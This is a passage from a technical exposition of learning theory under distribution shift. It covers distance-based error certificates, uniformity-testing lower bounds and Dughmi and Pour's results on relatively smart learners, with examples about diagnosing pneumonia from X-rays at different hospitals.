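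A small example shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the class has two rules that agree with each other and with the doctors on 80% of patients. On the other 20%, the first rule always predicts pneumonia and the second always predicts healthy. At A, half of these doubtful patients are sick, and the X-rays don't show which, so each rule has a training error of 10%. A standard learner picks one of the rules, say the first. Now suppose B's X-rays are distributed like A's, but all of the doubtful patients there are healthy. The second rule makes no errors at B, so λ is 10%, and the first rule errs on 20% of patients, which equals opt + λ. A predictor that tosses a coin for each doubtful patient errs on 10%, and would do equally well if they were all sick. Its MAE is zero because it disagrees with each rule on 10% of patients, which equals that rule's training error. The first rule's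 MAE is 10% because it disagrees with the second on 20% of patients, 10 points more than the second's training error.

So the learner gives up the chance of picking the better rule in exchange for protection against picking the worse one. A hospital might not accept diagnoses decided by coin toss, but Stavropoulos notes that standard techniques can remove the randomness if no single input has a large probability.

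He also proved that the benchmark is tight. SMAE(h) is exactly the largest amount by which h's test error can exceed λ when B's inputs are fixed and their labels can be anything. The maximum is reached when B's labels come from f, the rule that attains SMAE(h). The test error of h is then its disagreement with f, and λ is at most f's training error. So no bound of the form "λ plus something the certifier can calculate" can be smaller and still hold for every labelling. The hospital still can't calculate the bound, because it includes λ.

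### A stated limit on the shift

A hospital can bound the program's error at B by assuming that B differs from A by no more than a stated amount. The simplest version uses the total variation distance between the two distributions of labelled patients. By definition, no event's probability differs between the distributions by more than this distance, and that includes the event that the program mislabels a patient. If the distance is at most 0.1 and the error at A is 5%, the error at B is at most 15%. The bound is tight, because a tenth of the probability could move from patients the program gets right to patients it gets wrong. Under covariate shift, the distance between the distributions of labelled patients equals the distance between the distributions of unlabelled patients.

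Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used the Hellinger distance H instead. For distributions with probabilities p and q, H² = 1 − Σ√(pq), so H runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The certifier needs only the network's error at A and a limit ρ on H. Write the error at A as sin²θ, and let φ be the angle with cos φ = 1 − ρ². Their bound is then equivalent to

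test error ≤ sin²(θ + φ),

as long as θ + φ is at most 90°. An error of 5% corresponds to θ = 12.9° and a limit of 0.1 to φ = 8.1°, so the error at B is at most sin²(21.0°), or 12.9%.

Neither distance gives the tighter bound in every case. A Hellinger distance of 0.1 allows a total variation of up to 14.1%, which would give a looser bound of 19.1%. For the over-eighties at Hospital B, total variation gives a bound of 15%, while the Hellinger distance of 0.227 gives 27%.

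Earlier certificates of this kind needed smooth loss functions and had been computed only for small networks. Weber and colleagues calculated bounds with 99% confidence for the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and for the language models BERT and DeBERTa. They also generated 100,000 altered class mixtures for an image dataset and a collection of Yelp reviews. The measured errors stayed within the bounds by a clear margin, partly because the certificate also has to cover worse shifts of the same size.

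In another of their experiments, the certificate was nearly exact. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits whose colour revealed the label, then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a share γ of the digits keeps the original colours, a classifier with no training errors gets a certificate of 1 − γ, which is exactly the error of a classifier that relies on colour alone. The researchers could calculate the distance in these experiments because they had created the shifts.

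Later work extends the method or improves on it in particular settings:

- *C-RAG* (2024) applies the same bound to language models that retrieve documents before they answer.
- *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) puts the limit on the population of clients, which could be hospitals, instead of on the patients. The sampling margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of clients or the number of samples per client, whichever is smaller, so more patients can't make up for too few hospitals.
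- *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) derives a bound for recurrent networks that is much tighter than a Hellinger-based one in its experiments. Past a certain size of shift, the Hellinger-based bound gives no guarantee at all.

*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) puts a limit, ρ, on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one marginal into the other. The certificate is the training risk plus ρ times a constant that measures how fast the loss can change with the network's output and the output with the input. As stated, the theorem is false. A program that calls everyone healthy has a constant output, so the second term is zero and its certified risk is the same at every hospital. But its error is the share of patients who are sick, which covariate shift can change.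 The proof doesn't account for the probability of disease also varying from one X-ray to the next. Assuming that this probability changes slowly would repair the proof, but that is another assumption about labels, and A's data can't confirm it for patients unlike A's.

Knowing what kind of shift to expect can give a tighter bound on the error than knowing only a limit on the shift's size. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and 1.0% of the Indiana ones did. Suppose a program errs on 5% of patients at Mount Sinai and only the share of sick patients changes, so that sick patients look the same in both places and so do healthy ones. The Hellinger distance is then 0.37, and a certificate that uses only this distance bounds the error in Indiana at 46%. If we also use the assumption that only the share changes, the worst case is that all the errors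 are false alarms. The false alarm rate is then 5/65.8, or 7.6%, and the error in Indiana is at most 7.5%. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap, which arises because their certificate covers every shift within the limit and not just the expected one.

Someone has to justify the limit, wherever it comes from. Ben-David and colleagues note that nobody can accurately estimate total variation from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and Weber and colleagues say that how to estimate the Hellinger distance is largely an open problem. Showing that a limit is too low can be much easier. If the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospital systems remains above 99.9% accurate on new images, the total variation distance between NIH and Mount Sinai is at least 99.8%, and the squared Hellinger distance is at least 0.93. For a program with a 5% error, the Hellinger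 certificate exists only for squared distances up to 0.78. The pneumonia models got only moderately worse between these hospitals, but no correct limit on either distance could have certified that.

A hospital can set the limit by judgement, but then the certificate is no more reliable than that judgement. To derive the limit from B's X-rays instead, the hospital needs a test that detects whenever B lies outside the limit.

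## The trade-off between missed shifts and small certified error

Any such test uses a finite sample, and two different marginals can produce samples that look alike. The certifier must then allow for the marginal on which the learner does worse, which limits how small an error anyone can certify.

### A floor from a second marginal

Let C be a sound certifier in Dughmi and Pour's sense, which sees m unlabelled inputs. Let D be the marginal that the learner's designer had in mind and D′ any other admissible marginal. Write Dᵐ for the distribution of a whole sample of m inputs from D, and TV for total variation distance. By definition, no event that depends on the sample can differ in probability between Dᵐ and D′ᵐ by more than TV(Dᵐ, D′ᵐ). One such event is that C outputs more than 20%. So for every threshold t,

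P(C > t) on D ≥ P(C > t) on D′ − TV(Dᵐ, D′ᵐ).

The expected value of a number between 0 and 1 is the average, over all t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the number exceeds t. If we average both sides over t, the probabilities become C's expected outputs on D and on D′. Soundness requires the expected output on D′ to be at least the learner's error there, so

expected certificate on D ≥ error on D′ − TV(Dᵐ, D′ᵐ).

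The certified error can be no smaller than the learner's error under a shift that the certifier cannot detect. If the shift is partly detectable, this lower bound falls by at most the degree to which it is detectable. *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) gives the same argument for tests with only a yes-or-no output, where it is a standard way to prove that a testing problem needs many samples.

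The derivation also works for a move between hospitals if Hospital A's records are held fixed, C sees m of Hospital B's X-rays, and the exported program's error at B replaces the learner's error on D′. The patients over eighty in the first section don't produce a useful floor, though. Among 50 of B's patients, at least one is over eighty with probability 99.5%, so the distance is 99.5% and the right-hand side is negative. A shift must be both harmful and hard to notice to raise the floor.

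### A million inputs with ten thousand exceptions

Dughmi and Pour's *majority learner*, which always predicts the most frequent label in its training data, is vulnerable to shifts of this kind. Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible inputs, and every rule in the class gives one label to exactly 10,000 of them and the other to the remaining 990,000. If all inputs are equally likely, 50 labelled examples are almost always enough to identify the more common label, and the learner errs on about 1% of inputs.

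Now suppose that only 20,000 of the inputs occur, all equally often. Whichever 20,000 they are, the class contains a rule whose 10,000 exceptions are all among them. That rule gives each label to half of these 20,000 inputs, so a learner that predicts one label everywhere is wrong half the time. The definition uses the worst rule in the class, so the learner's error rate on this marginal is 50%.

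A certifier could easily guard against one particular set of 20,000 inputs by outputting 100% whenever all 50 inputs it received belonged to that set, which would almost never happen on uniform data. But soundness applies to every set of 20,000, and the certifier isn't told which one to check for.

Suppose the set is chosen at random. If the sample has no repeats, then by symmetry every list of 50 different inputs is equally likely, just as it is for a uniform sample without repeats. Only a repeat can therefore reveal the shift. Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs, and each pair coincides with probability 1/20,000, so the chance of a repeat is at most 1,225/20,000, or about 6.1%. Repeats are even rarer on uniform data, so the distance between the two distributions of samples is also at most 6.1%. A sound certifier must output at least 50% on average for every set of 20,000, and therefore also when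 the set is random. On uniform inputs it must then output at least 43.9% on average, although the learner's error there is about 1%.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the floor falls quickly once it starts to fall:

| Inputs seen | Chance of a repeat, at most | Lowest possible average certificate on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| 50 | 6.1% | 43.9% |
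| 100 | 25% | 25% |
| 142 | 50% | no floor |

At 142 inputs, this shift no longer rules out a small certificate, but others still do. Suppose 10,000 random inputs carry half of the probability and the other 990,000 share the rest. If those 10,000 are the exceptions, the learner's error is again 50%, but a pair of inputs coincides only about half as often as before. The floor is then 46.9% for 50 inputs, and it doesn't disappear until the certifier sees 200.

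These shifts exploit a finite list of equally likely inputs, but Dughmi and Pour have a version of the argument for any marginal. Draw M inputs from D and treat them as the entire population, each equally likely to turn up. For a hospital, this would mean that the same M people, originally a random sample of A's patients, came back again and again. As long as nobody comes twice, m visits to this hospital have exactly the same distribution as m new patients from A. The probability that somebody does come twice is at most m(m − 1)/2M. If Γ is the probability of no repeat, then

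expected certificate on D ≥ (average error on such pools − (1 − Γ)) / Γ.

Dividing by Γ makes this bound slightly stronger than the inequality above. For the majority learner with 50 inputs and pools of 20,000, it raises the lower bound from 43.9% to 46.8%. Dughmi and Pour use the result to show that some ordinary learners can match any certifiable error rate if they have roughly the square of the amount of data.

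### A certifier built on a uniformity test

With enough inputs, a small certificate becomes possible. Dughmi and Pour's certifier from the section on definitions, which relies on a uniformity test, achieves one for the majority learner. Let n be the number of possible inputs and ξ the share of them that carry the rarer label, which is 1% in the example. The certifier takes these steps:

1. If the sample is smaller than a fixed minimum size, output 1.
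2. If any input in the sample is not among the n expected ones, output 1.
3. Divide the sample into groups. In each group, calculate the share of pairs that coincide, and compare it with a threshold slightly above 1/n.
4. If at least half of the groups are below the threshold, output 3ξ. Otherwise, output 1.

The threshold works because uneven probabilities make repeats more likely. Two inputs from a marginal with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ coincide with probability Σpᵢ², which equals 1/n if the marginal is uniform and is larger otherwise. If the total variation distance from uniform is τ, the absolute differences between the pᵢ and 1/n add up to 2τ, so their squares add up to at least 4τ²/n. A pair then coincides with probability at least (1 + 4τ²)/n, and a threshold of (1 + 2τ²)/n lies halfway between this bound and the uniform value of 1/n.

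Dughmi and Pour choose a sample size at which the test has probability at least 1 − ξ of passing uniform data and probability at least 1 − ξ of failing any marginal further than ξ from uniform. For large n, every possible marginal falls into one of three cases.

If the inputs are uniform, the learner errs on at most a 2ξ fraction of them, and the certifier never outputs less than 3ξ. False alarms raise the certifier's average output to at most 4ξ.

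If the marginal is not uniform but is within ξ of uniform, the exceptions may have weight up to 2ξ, twice the usual amount. Dughmi and Pour add another ξ for the chance that the wrong label appears to be the common one in the training sample, so the learner's error is at most 3ξ. The factor of three is there so that the certifier is sound in this case even if the test always passes.

If the marginal is more than ξ away, the test fails with probability at least 1 − ξ, so the average output is at least 1 − ξ. An average output of at least 1 − ξ is enough because the majority learner's error is at most 75% on any marginal once the sample is large.

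On uniform data, the certifier outputs a bound of 3% when the error is about 1%. With this looser bound, it doesn't need to detect the smallest shifts. If it had to output exactly 1%, even the slightest increase in the weight of the exceptions would make the bound false.

### Why about √n inputs

In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of matching. In general, m inputs form about m²/2 pairs. If each pair matches with probability 1/n, repeats are rare until m is on the order of √n.

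A uniformity test has almost no evidence to use until the sample is large enough for repeats to be likely. Canonne illustrates this with a marginal that is uniform on a random half of the inputs, which is at a total variation distance of 50% from uniform. With n = 1,000,000 possible inputs, a sample of 100 contains a repeat with probability of about 1% under this marginal and 0.5% under the uniform one. Without a repeat, the two are indistinguishable. A sample of 1,000 contains on average about one repeat under the first marginal and half a repeat under the second, so they begin to be distinguishable.

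Paninski proved in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* that a sample on the order of √n/τ² is necessary and sufficient to detect every shift of size τ. His test counts the inputs that occur exactly once and reports a shift when there are too few. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) shows that counting pairs of identical inputs, as Dughmi and Pour's certifier does, requires the same sample size up to a constant factor.

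The factor 1/τ² matters a great deal in the example. Paninski's proof uses shifts spread as thinly as possible. The inputs form pairs, and in each pair one input becomes slightly more likely and the other slightly less. For τ = 1%, each probability changes by 2%, and the chance that two inputs coincide rises by only one part in 2,500. The test needs a very large number of repeats to detect such a small rise.

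Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives a formula from which we can work out how many. For large n, the best possible test does about as well as someone who sees a single number and must decide which of two bell curves it came from. The curves have a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are a distance

u ≈ 4mτ² / √(2n)

apart. At the best threshold, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to 32% for u = 2 and to 4.6% for u = 4. To keep both at 1%, u has to be about 4.65. With n = 1,000,000 and τ = 1%, this requires roughly 16 million inputs, or sixteen for every input that exists.

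Proven guarantees can require far more inputs than the best test needs. The theorem in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* has a constant of 3,200, so in this example it requires 8 billion inputs for a test that is right three times in four. By Kipnis's formula, the best test needs about 4.8 million for the same reliability. Dughmi and Pour could ignore such constants because their theorem concerns what happens as n grows and ξ shrinks slowly. But their certifier would be of no practical use with a million inputs and an error of 1%.

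Most of those 16 million inputs also go towards detecting harmless shifts. In Paninski's hard case, at worst, all the exceptions are among the inputs that became 2% more likely. The learner's error then rises from 1% to 1.02%, so the certificate of 3% would have been true without any test. A certifier for the majority learner only needs to detect when some 10,000 inputs carry too much weight.

### False alarms and misses

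A much cruder certifier works with far less data. Suppose it sees 320 inputs, outputs 1 if any input occurs twice or is not among the million, and outputs 3% otherwise. The 320 inputs form 51,040 pairs, so a uniform sample contains a repeat about 5% of the time. The average certificate on uniform data is then

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 100% = 7.85%,

or about 7.9%. False alarms contribute 5 points of this, more than the bound that the certifier outputs when all is well. Reducing that bound from 3% to 1% would lower the average only to about 6%, so a small average certificate requires a low rate of false alarms as well as a small bound.

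What about misses? If the learner's error after some shift is e, soundness in expectation requires

(chance of a miss) × 3% + (chance of an alarm) × 100% ≥ e.

The test may miss the shift up to 51.5% of the time when e = 50%, and may miss it 90% of the time when e = 12.5%.

The crude certifier satisfies this condition for every marginal on the million inputs, if the learner also has 320 labelled examples. Repeats are least likely when probability is spread evenly. So if the exceptions carry a given weight, the hardest shift to notice spreads that weight evenly over the 10,000 exceptions and the rest evenly over the other inputs. We then only have to check these shifts:

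| Weight of the exceptions (the learner's error) | Chance that the test misses the shift | Average certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform inputs) | no shift | 7.9% |
| 12.5% | 89% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 28% | 73% |

The margin is smallest in the middle row, where the average certificate is 1.4 points above the error. A weight above 50% adds nothing to the learner's error, because the exceptions are then the majority.

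A hospital that receives a single certificate might not find this reassuring. The certificate gives 3% on nearly nine samples out of ten when the true error is 12.5%, and on more than one in four when the true error is 50%. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability, like the one in TDS learning, would not allow either rate.

The certifier can catch the worst shift more reliably without a very large increase in sample size. With a little over 600 inputs, it can tolerate one repeat and raise an alarm at two. It then misses the 50% shift about 5% of the time, and the false alarm rate falls to less than 2%. Kipnis's formula gives a similar result for shifts of a given size. With 5% false alarms, reducing the miss rate from one half to 5% requires raising u from 1.64 to 3.29, so doubling the sample is enough.

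Mild shifts make the stronger guarantee require much more data. If a certificate of 3% must be true with 95% probability on every marginal, the test has to catch even a shift that brings the error to just above 3%. The chance that two inputs coincide is then only 4% higher than on uniform data. A test that counts repeats would need about 115,000 inputs to detect this difference with 5% false alarms and 5% misses. Its average certificate on uniform data would be 7.9%, which the crude certifier reaches with 320 inputs.

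The averaging method from the section on definitions is a compromise. It runs the crude certifier on 150 separate samples, which takes 48,000 inputs in total. The average of the certifier's outputs, plus the 10-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality, bounds the learner's error rate with 95% probability. On uniform data, this bound is typically about 18%.

No clever choice of test can avoid the trade-off when the sample is too small. For any test at all,

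chance of a false alarm + chance of a miss ≥ 1 − TV(Dᵐ, D′ᵐ).

This is the inequality at the start of the section, applied to a certifier that can output only 0 or 1. For 50 inputs and a random set of 20,000, the right-hand side is about 94%, so a test with 5% false alarms misses the shift at least 89% of the time. That is hardly better than raising the alarm at random on 5% of samples, which would miss the shift 95% of the time.

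### The cost of noticing every shift

A million possible inputs is a small number. If a hospital describes each patient by d yes-or-no features, such as fever and cough, there are 2^d possible records. Bun and colleagues point out that testing whether patients are uniformly distributed over these records takes on the order of 2^(d/2) samples. That is about a million patients for 40 features and about 10¹⁵ for 100, many times the number of people who have ever lived.

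*Testing Distributions of Huge Objects* (2022) derives nearly the same requirement from a random set of strings, similar to the random set of 20,000 inputs above. If d = 100 and the set contains 2^80 strings, only about one in a million possible patients ever occurs. Yet the records would look uniform until the hospital had seen on the order of 2^40 (about a trillion) patients.

Up to a constant factor, the uniform distribution is the hardest fully specified distribution to test. According to Canonne, on the order of √n/τ² samples are enough to test whether data come from any one fully specified distribution on n inputs, and some distributions require far fewer. But a hospital rarely has a full specification of its marginal. If the certifier knows neither A's distribution nor B's in advance and must compare samples from the two, the number of samples needed for a fixed τ rises from the order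 of √n to the order of n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, when n is a million, this is 10,000 samples instead of 1,000.

The number of samples required grows again if the test must also tolerate small differences. A uniformity test may fail data from a marginal that is only slightly non-uniform, though a hospital would probably prefer such data to pass. Canonne reports that a test needs on the order of n/log n samples to reliably pass all marginals within one fixed distance of uniform and fail all those beyond a larger one. Estimating the whole distribution would not take many more. Tolerating every small shift, harmless or not, therefore requires far more samples than flagging them all.

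Over continuous inputs, such as a blood pressure measured to unlimited precision, no finite sample is enough. Bun and colleagues mention this as a known fact, and Dughmi and Pour's pools show why. A pool consists of M inputs drawn from a continuous marginal D, and only these inputs can then occur. D gives this finite set a probability of zero, so the pool is at a total variation distance of 100% from D, the largest possible. The only sign of the change is a repeated input, which appears in m draws with probability at most m(m − 1)/(2M). For any m the tester chooses, a large enough M makes this probability as small as we like.

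A certifier can still give a small bound on continuous inputs, because a shift it cannot detect raises the floor only if the learner does badly under that shift. The majority learner does badly on small pools because its class has a rule for every choice of 10,000 exceptions. The straight lines from the first section have a VC dimension of only 3, so a learner that picks a line consistent with enough labelled examples has a small error on every pool, however large. For classes between these extremes, the certifier can limit its test to events that matter for the class. Bun and colleagues show that this restricted test can take a finite and often modest number of samples, even when testing for every shift is impossible.

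## How much data a certifiable guarantee costs

On uniform inputs, the majority learner from the last section errs about 1% of the time, but with 50 unlabelled inputs, any sound certifier for it must output at least 43.9% on average. A designer who expects uniform inputs can still be right to pick this learner. A hospital that doesn't know its marginal would rather have one learner that does about as well on every marginal as a learner designed for that marginal, but in general no such learner exists. Dughmi and Pour therefore require the learner to match only the error rates that someone could certify from unlabelled inputs. They proved that this is possible with roughly the square of the number of examples.

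### When the learner knows the marginal

In 1991 Benedek and Itai studied learning when the marginal is known exactly and only the labels are unknown. Their method uses a *cover*, a list of rules chosen so that every rule in the class disagrees with at least one listed rule on less than ε/2 of inputs. The learner builds the list before seeing any labels, then picks the listed rule with the fewest errors on the labelled examples. If the list has N rules, the learner needs on the order of ln(N/δ)/ε labelled examples to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ.

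A cover can be short even when the class is enormous, because most of the rules may be nearly identical under the marginal. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) gives an example. Suppose a patient's record consists of n independent yes-or-no features, and the diagnosis is one of them, but nobody knows which. The i-th feature is present in a fraction 1/log₂(3 + i) of patients, so the first is present in 50%, the second in 43% and the third in 39%.

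For ε = 20%, a rule based on any feature present in fewer than 10% of patients is almost the same as the rule "everyone is healthy". The cover needs only that rule and the rules for the roughly 1,020 features that are more common, whether a record has ten thousand features or ten trillion. Ignoring constant factors, about 50 labels are enough.

A learner that doesn't know which features are common has to consider all n. If n is large enough, many features will agree by chance with every diagnosis in the training data. By symmetry, the only useful fact about a new patient is then the number of these candidate features the patient has. The true feature changes that number by only one, which is small compared with the random variation from the others. Darnstädt and colleagues proved that for any number of labels, a large enough n keeps the learner's error close to 50%.

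The n in this argument is very large. With 20 labelled patients, half of them sick, a rare feature is unlikely to match all 20 diagnoses by chance until records have on the order of 10¹⁸ features. For a fixed n, knowing the marginal helps only to a limited extent. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, found that it reduces the number of labels needed by a factor on the order of log n for this class, and does not reduce it for the class of all possible rules. Darnstädt and colleagues give a more general limit for any class of finite VC dimension that includes the two constant rules. A learner that does not know the marginal needs at most about VC dimension × log(1/ε) times as many labels as one that does, if it is allowed twice the error rate.

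Unlabelled records can replace knowledge of the marginal. In the example, on the order of log(n/δ)/ε of them are enough to find the common features, but this number grows with n, so no fixed number works for every n. The paper's title answers that of an earlier paper, *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, in which Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) concluded that unlabelled data cannot improve worst-case guarantees without very strong assumptions about the labels. In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) proved that a finite unlabelled sample can't make an unlearnable problem learnable, whereas full knowledge of the marginal can.

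### Smart learning

Before anyone had found the hidden-feature example, Darnstädt and Simon (2011) asked in *Smart PAC-Learners* whether one learner could match all the specialists, meaning the best learner for each marginal. They proved that one can match most of them, provided someone first specifies how likely each marginal is. For any c above 1, there is a learner that, with the same number of labels as the specialist and twice its permitted error, fails at most 2c times as often. For each labelling rule, this holds on all but a share of marginals slightly larger than 1/c. With c = 10, the learner fails at most 20 times as often as the specialist on about 90% of marginals.

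The proof treats learning as a game against an opponent who picks the true rule at random from a distribution the learner knows. After seeing the labelled examples, the learner draws a rule at random, using each rule's probability given those examples. Suppose the specialist would output the rule h\*, and the true rule is further than ε from h\* with probability r. Given the examples, the learner's rule has the same distribution as the true one, so it is also further than ε from h\* with probability r. With probability at least 1 − 2r, both are within ε of h\* and therefore within 2ε of each other.

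This strategy does not use the marginal. But a stronger opponent can choose different probabilities for the rules on different marginals, and then the learner needs to know which probabilities apply. Darnstädt and Simon avoided this problem by averaging over marginals, which is why their theorem has exceptions. Two years later, the hidden-feature example showed that some exceptions are unavoidable.

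Benedek and Itai conjectured that a class can be learned under any marginal in a family if a single limit on the size of the cover holds for all of them. Kulkarni (1989) took up the question of learning under such a family in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*. Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 1994 in *A Metric Entropy Bound is Not Sufficient for Learnability*. Their counterexample applies only to learners that must output a rule from the class, while the 2013 example applies to all learners that have only labelled data.

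### Matching only what someone can certify

Dughmi and Pour attribute these failures to marginals that look alike but require different learners. The last section's pools of M patients show this in the hidden-feature example. If M is much larger than m², m visits from a pool look like m visits from the original marginal. If n is also large enough, every way of diagnosing the M patients agrees with some feature, so a learner with m labels can do no better than guess at random on the patients it hasn't seen. Any certifier that is sound for every marginal must therefore output close to 50%, even for the specialist, whose error on the original marginal is low.

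The new benchmark is the certifiable error rate defined earlier, which leaves out guarantees like the specialist's. Dughmi and Pour call a learner *relatively smart* if there are a constant α and a sample size σ(m, η) such that

learner's error on D with σ(m, η) labelled examples ≤ α × (certifiable rate at D with m inputs) + η

for every certifiable rate, every D, every m and every η between 0 and 1. The sample size may depend on m and η but not on D. If near-optimal rates happen to be certifiable on every marginal, a relatively smart learner approximately matches every specialist.

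### The one-inclusion-graph learner

The learner that Dughmi and Pour use comes from a 1994 paper by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Given the X-rays of M patients and the diagnoses of all but one, for example, it fills in the missing diagnosis.

The *one-inclusion graph* has a dot for each way in which some rule in the class labels the M patients, and a line between any two dots whose labellings differ on exactly one patient. When one diagnosis is missing, the others are consistent with either a single dot, which gives the missing diagnosis, or two dots joined by a line, in which case the learner has to choose between them. We can write down all these choices in advance by turning each line into an arrow that points to the labelling the learner will choose.

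If a particular dot is the true labelling, the learner errs on exactly those patients whose arrows point away from it. The learner's *leave-one-out error* is the share of patients it would get wrong if each diagnosis in turn were missing, which equals the number of outgoing arrows divided by M. The one-inclusion-graph (OIG) learner directs the arrows to minimize the largest number leaving any dot. It may also choose directions at random, in which case it minimizes the largest expected number.

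For thresholds on a line, the M patients have M + 1 possible labellings, which form a chain. If all the arrows point the same way, at most one arrow leaves each dot, and the error is at most 1/M. If the class contains every possible labelling, each dot has M lines, and on average half of them must point away from it, so the error is 50%. In a stranger case that Dughmi and Pour mention, the class consists of the rules that diagnose an even number of the patients as sick. No two of these labellings differ on exactly one patient, so the graph has no lines and the learner makes no errors, although the VC dimension is M − 1.

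A low leave-one-out error also means a low error on future patients. If all M patients are a random sample, each was equally likely to arrive last. The learner's expected error after M − 1 labelled examples is therefore at most the average, over samples, of its worst leave-one-out error.

### Why the OIG learner matches every certifiable rate

Suppose a certifier for some specialist, given m unlabelled inputs, outputs r on average when the marginal is D. The proof compares the specialist with the OIG learner on random pools of M patients from D.

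1. By the last section's argument about pools, the specialist's average error on them is at most r plus the chance that a patient comes twice in m visits.
2. More labels can only help the best learner for a pool. With M − 1 labelled visits instead of m, its average error is at most the bound in step 1.
3. In M − 1 visits, each member of the pool fails to appear with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. If a learner mislabels absent members at a rate q, its overall error is at least q/e, so q is at most e times that error. Predicting an absent member from the others is the leave-one-out task, because one can simulate the M − 1 visits by drawing from the M − 1 patients with known diagnoses.
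4. No learner has a lower worst-case leave-one-out error than the OIG learner on any pool. On average over pools, its leave-one-out error is therefore at most e times the bound in step 1, and this also limits its error on D.

Dughmi and Pour bound the chance of a repeat by m²/M. With M = e·m²/η, the OIG learner's error is at most e·r + η. For m = 100 and η = 0.05, this takes about 544,000 labelled examples. The usual birthday bound, m²/2M, would halve that number.

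Even so, the guarantee is modest. If 100 unlabelled inputs are enough to certify an error of 2%, the theorem guarantees that the OIG learner will err on at most 10.4% of patients after 544,000 labels. An older guarantee is far better for simple classes. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that the OIG learner's expected error after N labelled examples is at most the VC dimension divided by N + 1, so for straight lines in the plane, 100 labels are enough to guarantee an expected error below 3%. At 544,000 labels, the new guarantee is better only if the VC dimension is above about 57,000. The theorem matters most for classes of infinite VC dimension, where the older guarantee gives no bound.

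### Why the square is necessary

The majority learner's class shows why the OIG learner sometimes needs many more examples than a certifier does. In the last section's version, with 10,000 exceptions among a million inputs, 320 unlabelled inputs were enough for an average certificate of 7.9%. Suppose that "sick" is the rare label and a learner has seen 5,000 labelled examples, nearly all healthy. Some rule in the class fits all of them but labels 99% of inputs as sick, because the healthy examples are among its 10,000 exceptions. ERM may choose any rule that fits the data, so its error can be 98%. The OIG learner's error is close to 50%, because the class can label any 10,000 inputs in every possible way. Neither learner does well until it has more labelled examples than there are exceptions.

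For these marginals, the remedy is to use the majority learner. To show that every learner can face the same problem, Dughmi and Pour needed a class in which each marginal requires a different specialist. For large n, they randomly choose a huge collection of sets, each with n inputs, so that any two sets share few members. Each set S has its own rule, which labels the members of S as if by coin tosses and labels all other inputs 1.

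Learning is easy if the inputs are known to be uniform on S. Every rule except the one for S labels almost all of S as 1, so a few labelled examples are enough to choose between the rule for S and "always 1". A certifier for a learner specialised to S tests whether the inputs are uniform on S, which takes slightly more than √n inputs.

When a learner doesn't know S, very many sets contain all the labelled inputs it has seen and have rules that fit their labels. For almost any new input, about half of these rules give one label and half give the other. Dughmi and Pour proved that for every learner there is a set on which its error stays near 50% until it has nearly n labelled examples, which is close to the square of the number the certifier needs.

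This lower bound is asymptotic and has little bearing on samples of realistic size. In the construction, which has a parameter β, the certifier uses n^(1/2+3β) inputs, while any learner needs at least n^(1−β) labels. With β = 0.01, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as the 1.87th power of the certifier's sample size, but the certifiable rate in the proof is 7n^(−0.005), which is below 100% only when n exceeds about 10¹⁶⁹. A larger β lowers this threshold on n but also moves the exponent further below 2.

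### Cheaper learners and cheaper data

The OIG learner is hard to run because its graph can have exponentially many dots. ERM is often much easier to compute, but in March 2026 Dughmi and Pour left open whether it is relatively smart. The leave-one-out argument doesn't work for ERM. For example, if every rule labels at most one patient as sick and all the patients are healthy, an ERM learner that guesses "sick" whenever that fits the data gets every held-out patient wrong, while the OIG learner gets at most one wrong.

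In their September sequel, Dughmi and Pour answer the question by showing that every learner that outputs a rule from the class and makes no errors on the training data is relatively smart. GPT-5.6 Pro found the first proof, which required slightly more data, and further exchanges with the model led to the published version.

The proof uses Benedek and Itai's covers. Any given m inputs can be labeled in at most 2^m ways, so a specialist can output at most 2^m different predictors from them. If the class contained 2^(m+1) rules, every two of which differed on more than a share γ of a pool, the specialist could not be close to most of them, and its average error would be at least γ/4. A low certified error therefore implies that on a typical pool the class has a cover with fewer than 2^(m+1) rules. When the pool is split at random into two halves, each rule in such a small cover very probably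 has similar error rates on both halves, and every other rule in the class is close to one in the cover. A rule that makes no errors on the first half therefore makes few on the second, which stands in for future patients.

The sequel also shows that a semi-supervised learner can match the certifiable rate with only m labelled examples if it has 2m(m + 1)/η unlabelled ones as well. The learner pools all its inputs, including the one it has to classify. It then finds the best learner for that pool with m labels and uses that learner's prediction.

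For m = 100, η = 0.05 and a certifiable rate r, the three guarantees are:

| Learner | Labelled examples | Unlabelled inputs | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIG | 544,000 | none | 2.72r + 5% |
| ERM | 52 million | none | 128r + 5% |
| Semi-supervised | 100 | 404,000 | r + 5% |

The ERM guarantee is empty unless r is below about 0.7%. The semi-supervised guarantee suits a hospital much better, because the hospital can take X-rays from its files but has to pay doctors to label them. If 100 inputs can certify 2%, then 100 labels and 404,000 unlabelled X-rays guarantee an error of at most 7%.

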